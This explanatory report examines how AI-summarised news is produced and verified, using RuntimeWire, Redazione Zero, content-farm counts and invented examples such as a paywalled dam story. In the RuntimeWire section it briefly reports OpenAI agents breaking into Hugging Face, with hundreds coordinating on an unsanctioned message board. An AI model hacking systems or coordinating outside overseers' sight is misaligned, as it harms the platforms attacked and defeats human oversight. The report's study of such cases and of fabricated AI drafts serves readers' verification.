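# Verifying news written by automated summarisation

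## What is automatically summarised news, and how does it differ from reporting?

Automatically summarised news is news text that an AI system produces by condensing or rewriting existing material, most often articles from other outlets. It reaches readers as short items on news sites, newsletters, app digests, and the paragraph that a search engine places above its links. An automated summary may or may not name its sources.

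Summarised news depends on original reporting, in which a journalist obtains facts first-hand by interviewing people, watching events or reading documents. The person, document, dataset or recording a fact comes from is its primary source. An article whose facts all come from other published articles is a derivative article, whether a person or a program wrote it. An aggregator is a site or app that collects, links to or condenses other publishers' news, with or without AI. Some outlets, called AI-native newsrooms, have AI agents select, write and often check their stories. AI agents are programs that carry out chains of tasks by themselves. An AI content farm also publishes AI-written articles, but in bulk, with little human oversight and usually without disclosing that it uses AI.

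### One feature, published three ways

Kahn (2026) interviewed five people who run AI-native newsrooms in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy for *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, a feature published in October 2026 by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at Oxford. One of them, Ryan Merket, founded the American site RuntimeWire. In August his site published a story about OpenAI three hours before *Wired* did. OpenAI staff had told a security conference in Las Vegas how the company's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Merket had nobody at the conference. He told Kahn that he spotted the disclosure in a live transcript, judged it newsworthy and fed it to his system, which had a first version online about six minutes later.

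Kahn's interviews are original reporting. Her feature is the only source for what Merket told her, and if he disputed a quotation, her notes or recordings would settle it. The interviews can't show that the newsrooms work as well as their founders believe.

Some of the feature is also second-hand. Kahn links to *Wired* for the break-in, and her two sentences of background give the impression that more than 1,200 OpenAI agents carried out the hack together. "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", by the independent evaluator METR (August 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. The word "original" therefore fits individual claims better than whole articles.

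Nieman Lab, a Harvard site that covers the news industry, republished the feature on 1 December with Kahn's byline and a notice that the Reuters Institute published it first. This is syndication, the licensed republication of an article by another outlet. Readers get Kahn's full text and can quote it safely, but the second copy adds no evidence, because corroboration requires a source that did not get the claim from Kahn. A reader who finds only this copy may also mistake it for December news. *Inside the Rise of “AI-Native” Newsrooms Run by Autonomous Agents* (White, 2026), a newsletter roundup of 16 October, had already linked to the feature under its original headline. Sharing only a title and a link in this way is the simplest form of aggregation.

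The Media Copilot, a site about AI in journalism, published a three-minute condensation of a feature on 20 October. An AI system drafted it under the byline "The Copilot", and Abu-Fadel (2026, *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news*) was the human editor. This derivative article is fairly candid, since it links to the feature in its third paragraph and discloses the AI drafting at the foot of the page.

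Most of the summary follows Kahn's text closely, but one omission is easy to miss. Merket told Kahn that RuntimeWire holds a story back on three grounds: thin evidence, an account that it cannot verify, and a central fact that it cannot attribute to anyone. The summary leaves out verification. What it says is accurate, but anyone who reads only the summary learns a looser standard than the one Merket described.

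The summary also includes a caution, missing from Kahn's feature, that she did not independently audit the newsrooms' accuracy. This is useful, and it took no reporting, only a careful reading of the feature. A derivative article can add judgement or context in this way, but not facts from the field. The picture at the top, made by ChatGPT, shows an imagined scene in which a founder watches a dashboard publish a story while his rivals' monitors stay blank.

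### Machine-written, second-hand, false

People who distrust an article "because it's AI" often treat three separate worries as one: that no person wrote it, that its facts come from someone else's reporting, and that it is wrong. Any of these can be true without the others. An AI detector, software that estimates whether an AI system wrote a text, is relevant only to the first.

The blog post *A right-wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI* appears to have been written by a person in good faith, but it passed on another site's story that seems to be false. The story came from a site called The Editorial and described a conservative start-up that bought 47 weekly papers in Alabama, replaced much of their staff with AI and collapsed. The details were very specific, down to a retired teacher whose home-printed newsletter had seventy-three subscribers at $20 a year. After a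 reader raised doubts, the blogger added an apology at the top. The story did not seem to be real, some of the supposedly closed papers still appeared to exist, and The Editorial itself looked like a fully AI-generated newsroom.

RuntimeWire's scoop came out the other way. Software drafted it, the facts came from OpenAI employees speaking in public, and it held up.

Authorship is also a matter of degree. Merket picked the story, and his system researched and wrote it. The AI newsletter Forward Future points to a less clear case, a RuntimeWire investigation of some software files that the site labels as Merket's original reporting. The label may well be accurate about where the facts came from, but it doesn't show whether he searched the files himself or sent AI agents to do it.

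### Some hard cases

Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?* is mostly a human rewrite of other outlets' material. It draws on *Wired*'s account of how RuntimeWire beat *Wired* to the story, which it credits, and on RuntimeWire's own website. Its one piece of original reporting came from Merket, who told Gizmodo how he got the transcript. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had shared a photo on X that included a QR code for the conference's live captions. Anyone citing the QR code should therefore cite Gizmodo, but should cite the earlier sources for the rest.

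An AI system that writes up a lawsuit from the court filing works directly from the primary source, not from another journalist's account. Its facts are no more second-hand than those of a human court reporter who read the same filing and called nobody. Both can establish what the plaintiff alleges, but not that the allegation is true. The same applies to the conference transcript, except that live captions contain mistakes of their own, so a recording would be better evidence.

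Critics can fairly object that reporting ought to involve asking someone a question. Ingram's *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI* treats the RuntimeWire dispute as a repeat of an old argument about who counts as a journalist, which may never be settled. For a reader checking a claim, that argument matters less than whether the cited document exists and contains what the article attributes to it.

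Academic usage is stricter. Coddington and Molyneux (2023), in *Making Sources Visible*, reserve "firsthand" for what the journalist personally observed, and count interviews and documents as second-hand because the journalist depends on another's account. By that definition most news is second-hand, and they found direct observation in only 12% of 908 stories from American newspapers and news sites. Journalists tend to call interviews and documents original work. Their usage is more useful here because it distinguishes Kahn's feature from the summary of it.

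AP, the American news agency, supplies reports to newspapers, which print them marked "(AP)". In January 2010 *Newsday* carried one about a forthcoming study of local news in Baltimore, Pew Research Center's *How News Happens* (2010). AP's reporter worked from the study, so the report is original and *Newsday*'s copy is syndication. If a hundred papers had run it, a reader would still have had only one report. It was a good report. It credited newspapers with 61% of the fresh information on the week's main stories, which is the sum of the study's figures for general newspapers (48%) and specialist ones (13%).

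**An AI answer at the top of a search page.** Google now answers many searches with an "AI Overview" (Fortune, 2025). This is also an automated summary, usually of several pages, which may include original reports, reprints of a single wire story, derivative articles and primary documents. The answer can't be classified as a whole, so a reader has to open the links and sort the claims. Four links that agree may lead back to one reporter.

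The format hides this. Daudens (2026), in *Your journalism. Someone else's AI. Now what?*, recounts a discussion with Zach Seward of *The New York Times*, who worries that an answer compressed from many sources looks more objective because readers can no longer see where one source ends and another begins. Nathalie Malinarich of the BBC, at the same event, expected audiences to use the BBC's journalism without knowing whose it was. Both employers have an obvious interest in being visible, but readers also need attribution, the words that identify a claim's source, because without it they have nowhere to start checking.

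### A faithful summary can be false

A summary is faithful if it states nothing that its source does not support. Suppose a local paper prints this invented sentence: "The Mill Street bridge will close for six weeks from 3 March, the council's engineer said on Tuesday." Suppose also that the engineer misremembered, and that the signed contract provides for sixteen weeks. Now take two summaries of the sentence, each with a link to the paper:

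- "Mill Street bridge will close for six weeks from 3 March."
- "Mill Street bridge will close for sixteen weeks from 3 March."

The six-week version is faithful to the newspaper article but false. The sixteen-week version is true, perhaps because the AI system garbled a number or picked it up elsewhere, but it is unsupported by the article it cites. A reader who checks only that article will accept the false summary and reject the true one. To find the error, the reader has to check the contract. Following a claim back through its retellings to the original reporting or the primary source is called tracing.

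Both summaries also left out the attribution to the council's engineer. "The bridge will close for six weeks, the council's engineer said" would have been true, because she did say it. Without the attribution, the summariser states the closure as fact, so the mistake becomes the summariser's as well.

Automated fact-checks often only compare a summary with its source. An AI system assembled PULSE's *Oh Lord, AI Reporters Are Actually Breaking Big News* (2026), an item about the RuntimeWire affair, from five headlines. The item carries a tick and the words "fact-checked: all claims supported by sources". That label may be accurate, but it would be just as accurate if the headlines were wrong. The Alabama blog post would probably have qualified for the same label.

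### Older than AI

Journalists have long rewritten other people's news. Nineteenth-century editors cut items from other papers and reprinted them, and the American and British governments subsidised the exchange of newspapers by post. Cordell (2015), in *Reprinting, Circulation, and the Network Author in Antebellum Newspapers*, quotes Louis F. Anderson, who took over the *Houma Ceres* in 1856 and promised readers he would often use his "principal assistant", the scissors.

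The web made copying faster. The Pew Research Center's Baltimore study followed six big local stories for a week in July 2009 and found that 83% of the items about them contained nothing new. One story concerned a plan to put listening devices on buses. A small website broke the news, a *Baltimore Sun* reporter noticed it days later, and the transit agency dropped the plan within hours. Ten of the 14 local items then presented the plan as still under consideration, so outdated news spread without AI. *The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2019) found that, in France, other sites reproduced a quarter of online news stories in under four minutes, and that only 33% of online content was original.

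Copying was already fast, but rewriting took a person's paid time until AI sped it up. RuntimeWire's six minutes covered research, drafting and publication. Moj Kraj, one of the outlets in Kahn's feature, generates roughly 100 drafts a day on Croatian localities from more than 2,000 sources, according to Abu-Fadel's summary. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news* describes a company that lets a one-person newsroom automate its writing, publishing and marketing. When another version costs almost nothing, outlets have little reason not to make one, so a claim can be rewritten more times before anyone reads it.

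Coddington and Molyneux compare this to the game of telephone, because every extra link in the chain adds another chance for error and another party the audience has to trust. The RuntimeWire story went through such a chain within days. Gizmodo's writer, working partly from *Wired*, called the site's prose flat and mechanical, one sentence after mentioning *Wired*'s reporter Lily Hay Newman. 商傳媒's *AI驅動新聞網站搶先揭露科技消息 人機協作模式引發媒體業討論* (2026), a Taiwanese article based on Gizmodo's that appeared on the news portal yam, attributed that opinion to Newman.

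## How does an AI system write a news article from other people's reporting?

Automated news systems follow much the same steps whoever runs them. Software monitors a set of sources, picks a story, fetches the text, extracts the facts, writes a draft, checks it and publishes it, often in more than one format or language. People may step in at any stage or not at all. *How I Built RuntimeWire* (Merket, 2026) describes one such system in unusual detail. Merket wrote it in May, when his site launched, and has probably changed some settings since.

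### Watching and choosing

Every 30 seconds, a program at RuntimeWire checks which of its sources are due for a visit. The sources are RSS feeds (machine-readable lists of a site's newest items), ordinary web pages, Threads, and lists of accounts on X. When the program finds a post on X, it collects the author's whole thread, up to about 50 posts, because the opening post is often only meant to draw readers in. It stores everything in a database as an unpublished candidate.

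Merket made the main decision at this step when he chose the sources, before any story existed. His system will miss whatever nobody puts online, and if forty of its sources rewrite the same agency report, it will find that one report forty times. But it can keep checking sources that rarely produce news. Salkever, a former technology editor of *BusinessWeek*, points out that an agent can inspect 100 software releases, find nothing in 99 of them and still be useful. He now works for a foundation that promotes AI agents, so he is likely to be enthusiastic about them, but the point also holds for court filings and council agendas that no local paper can pay anyone to read.

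Next, a language model acts as what Merket calls the assignment editor. It takes up to 25 candidates at a time, removes duplicates and scores the rest, so that a funding scoop ranks differently from a rehash of yesterday's press release. In May this model was GPT-5 mini, which is small and fast. The system drops anything older than about 48 hours. This keeps out stale news, but it could also exclude an unreported document that someone notices a week late.

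RuntimeWire publishes very few of the stories it considers. Merket wrote to Ingram that it had published 1,627 articles in its first 11 weeks, 2.3% of 71,796 stories. Ingram describes the 71,796 as stories "written", but Merket says the system writes up only the stories it has approved, so they are probably candidates. That would mean the system considers about 930 candidates a day and publishes 21 articles.

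Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news site, chooses its stories once a day. Kahn describes two agents, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, that gather the news separately each morning before automated checks filter it. The two models may disagree usefully about what matters, though both may have read the same agency report. In a public charter, the publisher, a software developer named Emilio Salmeri, also rules out crime and court reporting, medical advice and dosages. These rules are cautious, but anyone who relies on the site for Italian news won't hear about a major trial and has to read the charter to find out why.

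### Fetching the text

Once the system has chosen a story, a program requests the web page and tries to separate the article from the menus, advertisements and links around it. This can fail even when the article is free to read.

A web page usually carries metadata, hidden labels that the publisher provides for search engines and social networks. The labels on the Reuters Institute's page for Kahn's feature include a title and a one-sentence description, but the author field is empty and there is no publication date. The closest thing to a date is the name of the picture's folder, "2026-10". Nieman Lab's syndicated copy has fuller labels, including Kahn's name and the date 1 December. A system that read only the labels would get no author or date from the first page, and the right author but a date weeks too late from the second.

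Labels can mislead in other ways. Daily Baltic's *AI news outlet beat human journalists to hacking story* (2026) has "editor" in its author field, although the page credits a commentary by Kristjan Port for the Estonian broadcaster ERR. The article's description breaks off mid-sentence.

### What the system has when the original is paywalled

A paywall makes partial text the normal case. Suppose that an invented newspaper, the *Northmoor Echo*, publishes this article and lets non-subscribers see only the headline and the first sentence:

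> **Water firm knew of dam crack for nine months**
>
> Northmoor Water knew about a crack in the Hale dam nine months before it told residents in December, according to internal emails that the *Echo* has read. A former employee supplied the emails. In one, dated 4 March, an engineer reports the crack to her manager. The company said that an inspection in April found the crack superficial and the dam safe. It declined to release the report. Ruth Adeyemi, a dam engineer who studied photographs of the crack for the *Echo*, said she could not tell from them whether the company was right.

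What a draft can truthfully contain depends on which piece of this the system has.

| What the system has | What a draft can truthfully contain | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Headline and opening sentence | The *Echo* reports, citing internal emails, that the company knew nine months before it told residents | The inspection, the company's defence, the engineer's doubt |
| Page metadata | The *Echo* has an article on the crack, perhaps with a date and a reporter's name | Nearly all the facts |
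| Search excerpt: "... found the crack superficial and the dam safe ..." | These words appear on the *Echo*'s page | Who said them |
| Another site's rewrite | That site attributes certain claims to the *Echo* | Anything the rewriter dropped, and any sign of what the rewriter changed |
| Syndicated copy | Everything in that copy | Passages cut for length, later corrections, sometimes the original date |
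| Licensed feed | Everything the licence covers | Possibly the full text, if the licence covers only headlines or summaries |
| Full text obtained despite the paywall | Everything the *Echo* reported | A page where readers without a subscription can check it |

The search excerpt is the most likely of these to mislead. A search engine picks out the words that match a query, and here it has cut off "the company said". A draft that reports the dam as safe presents the company's defence as an established fact. A search for "Hale dam crack manager" might return the engineer's email instead, and the system would then write a much more alarming article from the same page.

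Another site's rewrite is riskier than it looks because it usually reads as a complete article, with nothing to mark what the rewriter left out. If the rewriter has changed "knew about a crack" to "ignored a dangerous crack", the system has no other text to check it against. A truthful article would name both the site and the *Echo* as sources, but many systems would probably name only the *Echo*, whose article they never had.

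Publishers decide how much of their reporting to give AI systems. News Machines, a newsletter about AI and publishing, describes *TIME*, *The Economist* and Dow Jones, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, as taking different approaches to what they expose to AI agents. So a reader can't tell from the words "licensed content" on a site whether the system had a whole article or a paragraph.

An AI system can also get text from behind a paywall in several ways. Some publishers' servers send the whole article to the browser and then cover it with a subscription notice, so a program that reads the underlying code gets everything. Others admit search engines' crawlers, and a program can pose as one. A subscriber can also paste the text into a chatbot. A site that takes the full text without permission may publish a more accurate summary than one that respects the paywall and works from the opening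 sentence, but it has a reason not to mention how it got the text.

Even the full article does not include the emails, so a system can report only what the *Echo* says they contain.

### Extracting facts and drafting

Some systems first turn the text into a list of facts (who did what, when, how many, according to whom) and then write from the list. Others draft directly from the text. A list makes later checking easier, but it tends to lose the small words attached to a fact. "The company said that an inspection in April found the crack superficial" can become "April inspection: crack superficial". Every later step works from the list, so the attribution to the company stays lost.

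Here is the kind of story that a model might write if it had only the *Echo*'s headline and opening sentence, and its instructions called for four sentences:

> Northmoor Water has come under fire after it emerged that the company knew about a crack in the Hale dam for nine months before telling residents. Internal emails reveal that managers were aware of the damage but failed to act. The revelations raise serious questions about safety at the site. Northmoor Water did not respond to a request for comment.

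The nine months and the emails come from the *Echo*, and the rest is padding or invention. Nobody in the opening sentence criticises the company, so "come under fire" has no support. "Failed to act" contradicts the company's account of an April inspection, which is behind the paywall. The last sentence is the worst, because nobody requested comment and the company had answered the *Echo*.

Language models write what usually comes next, and a story about leaked emails usually includes some criticism and a line about the company's response. The draft therefore reads like a complete article, and its unsupported sentences sound as certain as its supported ones. A truthful version would be shorter and duller: "The *Northmoor Echo* reports that Northmoor Water knew about a crack in the Hale dam nine months before it told residents. The newspaper cites internal emails. The rest of its article is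 for subscribers only." Operators can ask for this by instructing the model to use only the source and to stop when the source material runs out, but requiring a fixed length works against those instructions.

Such instructions don't always prevent invention. PULSE, whose item on RuntimeWire rests on five headlines, says it works under a "strict no-invention contract". Yet the item ends by telling readers that they "can expect continued analysis" from *Wired*, Gizmodo and others, a prediction that headlines about past events can't support. This prediction is harmless, but a system that adds one to round off a paragraph could do the same in a story about a dam, where it might cause harm.

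A summariser can also mistake a gap in its input for a gap in the original article. AInauten, a site that summarises AI news, called the sourcing thin in its digest of *Wired*'s RuntimeWire article, partly because details of the "actual time advantage" were missing. But *When an AI news site breaks a story* (Roush, 2026) quotes a passage from *Wired* that gives the advantage as more than three hours. Most likely, the digest's writer, human or machine, had only a teaser and assumed that details missing from it were also missing from the article.

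### Checks, and where people step in

After drafting comes checking, and here the newsrooms in Kahn's feature differ most.

At Redazione Zero, no human sees an article before it is published. Separate AI verifiers check each article and can block it, and another AI editor writes an editorial explaining the day's choices. Salmeri sets the rules and accepts the consequences. A verifier can catch a garbled number by comparing the draft with the texts the system collected. If a paywall cuts those texts off, the verifier cannot show that "did not respond to a request for comment" is false, although a strict one would flag the sentence as unsupported. Verifiers can also misread text. According to Abu-Fadel, one of the site's four published corrections involved a misinterpreted fact-check.

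Moj Kraj, the Croatian local news service, covers more than 124 localities, generating about 100 drafts a day and then selecting which to publish. Its developer, Tihomir Jauk, has the system score each draft on neutrality and other criteria, and 20 to 30 score high enough to appear. This high rejection rate is a good sign, since it suggests that the threshold is selective. But a neutrality score measures how a sentence reads, so a draft could score well on neutrality while saying that a school will close on Friday when it closes on Thursday.

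Tucson Daily Brief, in Arizona, divides stories by what is at stake. Routine items assembled from RSS feeds go out automatically, and people review the rest. The founder, Nicholas De Leon, edits and fact-checks every town hall meeting draft produced by what he calls a "live AI reporter". He says these drafts are about 90% ready for publication. That figure seems to describe how much editing they need. It is hard to convert into an error rate because the remaining 10% could be a clumsy paragraph or the wrong result of a vote. The weak point in this design is that somebody has to decide in advance which kinds of story are routine, and a mistake in a road closure notice can cause more trouble than one in a report on a dull meeting.

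At Montreal's *Journal Métro*, editor-in-chief Olivier Robichaud, the paper's only human employee, verifies every AI draft before it appears, so the paper can publish only as much as he can check. Mediahuis, a European newspaper group, is testing a similar process on a larger scale. According to Aspen Digital, one agent may scan feeds from parliament, another writes, others handle fact-checking and legal review, and a human editor makes the final decision. No reporter works on these stories.

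None of these reviews can make up for a source that is wrong or cut off by a paywall unless the editor phones people to check the story, which adds some original reporting.

RuntimeWire falls somewhere in the middle, and its own descriptions don't fully agree. Every story carries Merket's byline because, he told Kahn, he answers for all of them. RuntimeWire promises on its ethics page, which Gizmodo quotes, that "the pipeline starts and ends with people". Yet Salkever, citing RuntimeWire, reports that Merket made the final publishing decision on roughly six in ten stories over one month, and that many articles went out with no human intervention. Merket told *Wired* that he ran the site by iMessage while camping in a national park, and published more than 80 articles that week. The promise is consistent with these reports only if writing the rules counts as taking part. Merket's byline therefore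 means that he will answer for a mistake, but it isn't evidence that he read the story before it was published.

For the conference scoop, the founder, Merket, gave his agents the live transcript during the session. The agents compared it with information about the speakers, official material and records of earlier incidents before the first version appeared.

The six minutes don't include the time he spent finding the transcript and deciding that it was news. A first version written during the talk also can't include anything the speakers said later. Still, RuntimeWire published more than three hours before *Wired*, which had journalists at the conference. Kate Knibbs, who wrote about this for *Wired*, complained that RuntimeWire had no writers. *Wired* also quoted Nicholas Diakopoulos, who runs a computational journalism laboratory at Northwestern University and isn't sure that AI-written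 news sites have much of an audience. Merket conceded to the magazine that some of his stories get almost no traffic, though others draw tens of thousands of readers.

Ingram, a technology journalist with decades of experience, read the six-minute story, which ran to about 1,500 words. He found it clear and comprehensive, with useful facts he hadn't seen elsewhere, and would not have guessed that AI agents wrote it. Gizmodo thought it lacked the insight "between the lines" that a good reporter adds. Both can be right, since a transcript records what speakers said in public but little about why they said it. Neither Ingram nor Gizmodo reports a factual error in the story.

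### Publishing, translating and reposting

When a story is ready, RuntimeWire's software tags it, links it to the companies and people involved, and publishes it immediately or on a schedule. The system can also turn it into a narrated video, a podcast episode and an item in an email. Each format is another summary, and a correction to the web page won't appear in an email that subscribers have already opened.

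Other sites then pick up the story. Citybiz, which mostly publishes press releases for a fee, produced its own AI-written account of how an AI newsroom had beaten human newsrooms. Ingram sees a risk in machines rewriting other machines' work, but wonders whether it is any worse than technology writers rewriting each other.

Translation adds a step that most readers can't check. *The newspaper without journalists*, an article in the Italian business daily Il Sole 24 Ore about a site with invented reporters, is labelled "Translated by AI" in its English version and links to the Italian one. That is good practice, because a reader can compare a doubtful sentence with the original. Checking is harder when someone translates and condenses at the same time. Daily Baltic's English digest of the Estonian commentary describes an outlet with no journalists whose system continuously searches for signs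 of new events. That is a fair description of how RuntimeWire usually works, but the conference story began with a man scrolling through X.

商傳媒's Taiwanese version, based on Gizmodo's, errs in the other direction by overstating human involvement. Gizmodo says the site has "at least some degree" of human oversight, but 商傳媒 says human editors help confirm the story after the AI has done its work. A reader in Tallinn would picture a newsroom with no people in it, while a reader in Taipei would picture editors checking the copy. A person could have written either version.

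### What it costs

The 404 Media article *I Paid $365.63 to Replace 404 Media With AI* reports what it cost to set up an automatic news site in June 2024. A journalist at 404 Media, a technology news site owned by its reporters, hired a freelancer in Turkey through the marketplace Fiverr. Two days later, the journalist had a fully automatic news site running on ChatGPT. On one Monday it published 53 articles, including an uncredited rewrite of a story he had published that day. The articles were short, in perfect English and, as far as he could tell, accurate. The site did not need one of the most advanced models of the time.

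RuntimeWire costs about $100 a day to run, Merket told *Wired* in August 2026. At 21 articles a day, that is a little under $5 each. The Dissent, a site about San Francisco that a portfolio analyst runs in his spare time, costs under $1,000 a month. It mostly aggregates, and *Wired* found that it doesn't link to its sources, although it promises "full provenance" for every story.

These prices aren't directly comparable, since 404 Media paid to set up a site and the later figures are running costs. Copying was already cheap in 2024. Now $100 a day buys a system that also looks things up, checks its drafts and makes the podcast. That figure excludes Merket's own time, which he puts at 14 to 16 hours a day.

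## Who publishes such articles, and how many are there?

Automated news sites cost only a few dollars an article, so almost anyone can run one, and their operators range from spammers to the owners of respected business titles. Nobody knows exactly how many derivative articles they publish, because the available counts instead cover websites that publish AI text in bulk without disclosing it and newspaper articles that look machine-written. Both counts can include text that isn't derived from other articles, such as weather reports generated from official data, and both exclude articles that people rewrote by hand.

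### Counting websites

NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, keeps the best-known list of AI content farms. In March, NewsGuard (2026) announced that it had identified 3,006 and that the total was growing by 300 to 500 a month. Software from Pangram Labs, which makes an AI detector, first flags sites where a substantial portion of the text appears to be AI-written. NewsGuard's analysts then review the results and remove false positives. A site goes on the list only if it also fails to disclose its use of AI clearly and would look to an average reader like the work of human journalists.

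NewsGuard's public tracker adds a fourth condition. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, requires strong evidence that the site publishes without significant human oversight, such as chatbot error messages in its articles. A site whose editor carefully reads every undisclosed AI draft would therefore qualify under the March announcement but not under the tracker.

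NewsGuard's first count found 49 sites in April 2023, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported at the time. The total was 1,121 in November 2024 (O'Connor, 2024, *Watch Out*). An update after the March announcement took it past 3,700, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm*. At the pace NewsGuard announced in March, that increase would take about two months.

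Some of the rise in the count since 2023 also comes from a better method. NewsGuard's analysts originally searched for phrases that chatbots commonly produce, so they mostly found sites whose operators had not deleted them. A detector can find existing sites that those searches missed.

Even so, NewsGuard's list is probably far too short. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports that the journalist Jean-Marc Manach has identified more than 15,000 sites in France alone, five times NewsGuard's March total for 16 languages. Manach began in early 2024, when Google Alerts sent him to unfamiliar news sites whose journalists turned out not to exist. The sites' articles were translations from outlets such as Politico and Euronews, or AI paraphrases of real journalists' work, so his count is closer than NewsGuard's to a count of derivative news sites. He and NewsGuard may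 define these sites differently, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Manach also found that fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites, so there are many fewer publishers than site counts suggest.

NewsGuard and Pangram both benefit commercially from a large and rising number, because NewsGuard licenses its list to advertisers who want to keep their advertisements off such sites, and Pangram sells detection. Given Manach's count, this interest doesn't seem to have inflated the total, but it may affect the claims made about it. O'Connor wrote that a website claiming to cover local news was more likely than not to be fake. The 1,121 sites on the list at the time can't support that by themselves, because researchers found more real American newspapers than that online the following summer.

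### Counting newspaper articles

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025, and ran them all through Pangram's detector. They reported the results in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. The detector labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and about 4% as mixed, or 9.1% in all. "Mixed" means that some passages looked human-written and others didn't. The label can't show whether the reporter used AI to draft, translate or polish.

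The researchers read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and only seven disclosed any use of AI, so few readers would have known about it. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI use.

The share of articles flagged varies widely by circulation, language and owner. The detector flagged 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It flagged 8% of articles in English and 31% of those in other languages, mostly Spanish. Machine translation does not seem to explain this gap, because the detector's scores usually fell when the researchers machine-translated 300 English articles. Two chains, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, had rates above 15%, while Hearst's was below 1%. One newspaper in the sample, the *Argonaut*, consisted entirely of AI-generated articles attributed to invented reporters.

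The audit covers only newspapers with working RSS feeds, so it excludes broadcasters, print-only papers and web-only outlets. Its data are from the summer of 2025, almost a year before RuntimeWire launched, and the share is probably higher now.

Pangram also has an interest here, since its chief executive, Max Spero, co-wrote the paper. NewsGuard relies on the same detector, so a flaw in it would distort both counts, and their agreement that AI text is widespread is weaker evidence than it looks. Russell and colleagues did test a rival detector, GPTZero, which agreed with Pangram on 88% of 1,000 articles. Detector errors on human writing are also too rare to explain more than a small part of the 9.1%.

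### Established names

Quartz, a business news site, differs from the usual content farm in that its newsletters appear to contain original journalism and it recently launched an investigative podcast. However, in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, Waugh (2026), of the British trade publication Press Gazette, found that a single byline, Cris Tolomia, accounted for nearly all of the website's daily reporting. Waugh counted at least 52 articles by Tolomia on 8 October, about one every nine minutes of an eight-hour day, on subjects from dog breeds to cybersecurity. Most were rewrites of other sources.

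The pace alone is strong evidence of automation, and a detector also rated one Quartz feature as entirely AI-written. Tolomia appears to be a real digital marketing expert, but Quartz gives no biography, photograph or email address. The Canadian software company Redbrick bought Quartz in 2025 and planned to integrate it into a business that makes money from newsletters. Waugh's explanation is that Redbrick now cares mainly about those newsletters and fills the website cheaply.

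Decrypt, which covers cryptocurrency, is more open about its machine-written stories, which carry the byline "Decrypt Agent". The byline first appeared in March 2026, according to the researcher Andrey Sergeenkov. In July, Decrypt laid off several writers, and by 20 October the agent had written 625 articles, or about three a day. These details come from another Press Gazette investigation by Waugh, excerpted in *Crypto news sites using AI to produce content* (Roush, 2026). The order of events suggests that Decrypt replaced its writers with software, but doesn't quite prove it, because other cryptocurrency sites were also cutting staff.

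### Bought-up titles

*How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026), an investigation for the technology site Futurism, reports that Brown Brothers Media bought publications known for particular subjects, such as space travel or parenting, and filled them with AI-generated articles, many thousands a month by the reporters' count. The reporters also found plagiarism and fake authors with fraudulent credentials. Former insiders told them that the company had fired a large proportion of its writers as it adopted generative AI.

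The company claimed in 2025 to have more than 50 million page views a month, a figure that outsiders can't easily verify. Futurism's screenshots show the company's titles, including *VegOut*, *Silicon Canals* and *Space Daily*, at the top of Google News's personalised page.

When the reporters began asking questions, the company started deleting large amounts of content. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reported that by 30 September, thirteen days after the investigation appeared, the company had stopped publishing, at least for the time being. Google had offered only a generic comment before then. *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) lists the sites that Futurism linked to the company.

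Some publishers use the names of real reporters instead of inventing them. Billy Penn, a Philadelphia news site owned by the public broadcaster WHYY, spent months watching several local titles there and in New Jersey. Deck (2026), in *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?*, reports that at least three journalists had author pages on centraljersey.com with stories they hadn't written and photographs of other people. One of them, Ken Downey Jr., works for WHYY. Looking up the byline would have led a reader to a real journalist who had nothing to do with the story, though the check is sensible on most sites.

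### Sites that belong to someone with a client

National Today looked like a source of local news from all over the United States. AMPLIFY (2026) describes it as a project of TOP Agency and cites Futurism's reporting that National Today reworded other outlets' journalism, sometimes copying quotations. AMPLIFY is a rival public relations firm and has an obvious reason to publicise the scandal. Dave's Computer Tips, a blog, also names TOP Agency as the operator, but the blog may have relied on the same reporting.

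The blog reports that National Today called the astronaut Reid Wiseman "John Doe" and his late wife "Jane Doe", names that Americans use for unidentified people. It also reports that National Today did the same to the governor of Iowa and made up a quotation from the Pope. Even a tired human rewriter would probably not replace a known person's name with a placeholder.

Bernstein (2026), a consultant whose firm sells online services, puts the number of AI-generated pages in one section of the site at more than 850,000. NewsGuard's method would count them all as one site. Google removed the section from its search index within days of the section's exposure, and ChatGPT soon largely stopped citing it. Although a public relations firm ran the site, these findings suggest that the pages were meant more to attract search traffic than to promote the firm's clients.

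The Wire by Acutus is a clearer case of advocacy, and how it worked is unusually well documented. In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, received an interview request from a "Michael Chen" who offered only written questions. Calvin forwarded it to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, which investigates AI companies and is critical of OpenAI. For *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston ran all 94 of the site's articles through Pangram, which flagged 69% as fully AI-generated and 28% as partly AI-generated.

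He didn't have to rely on the detector, because anyone could read the site's code, which included a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and fields for an "AI interviewer". The site also exposed its editing records, which showed that an automated reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision. The site published all 42 anyway. In a typical article, the first and last problems were resolved 44 seconds apart. At least one expert, the Harvard professor Joseph Fuller, gave Acutus a quotation believing that independent journalists produced the site.

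Who owns the site is much less certain. Johnston's case rests on a chain of connections:

- Only four posts on X linked to Acutus, and Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them.
- Several articles favoured interests on Novus's client list. One quoted Hynes himself without mentioning any connection to the site.
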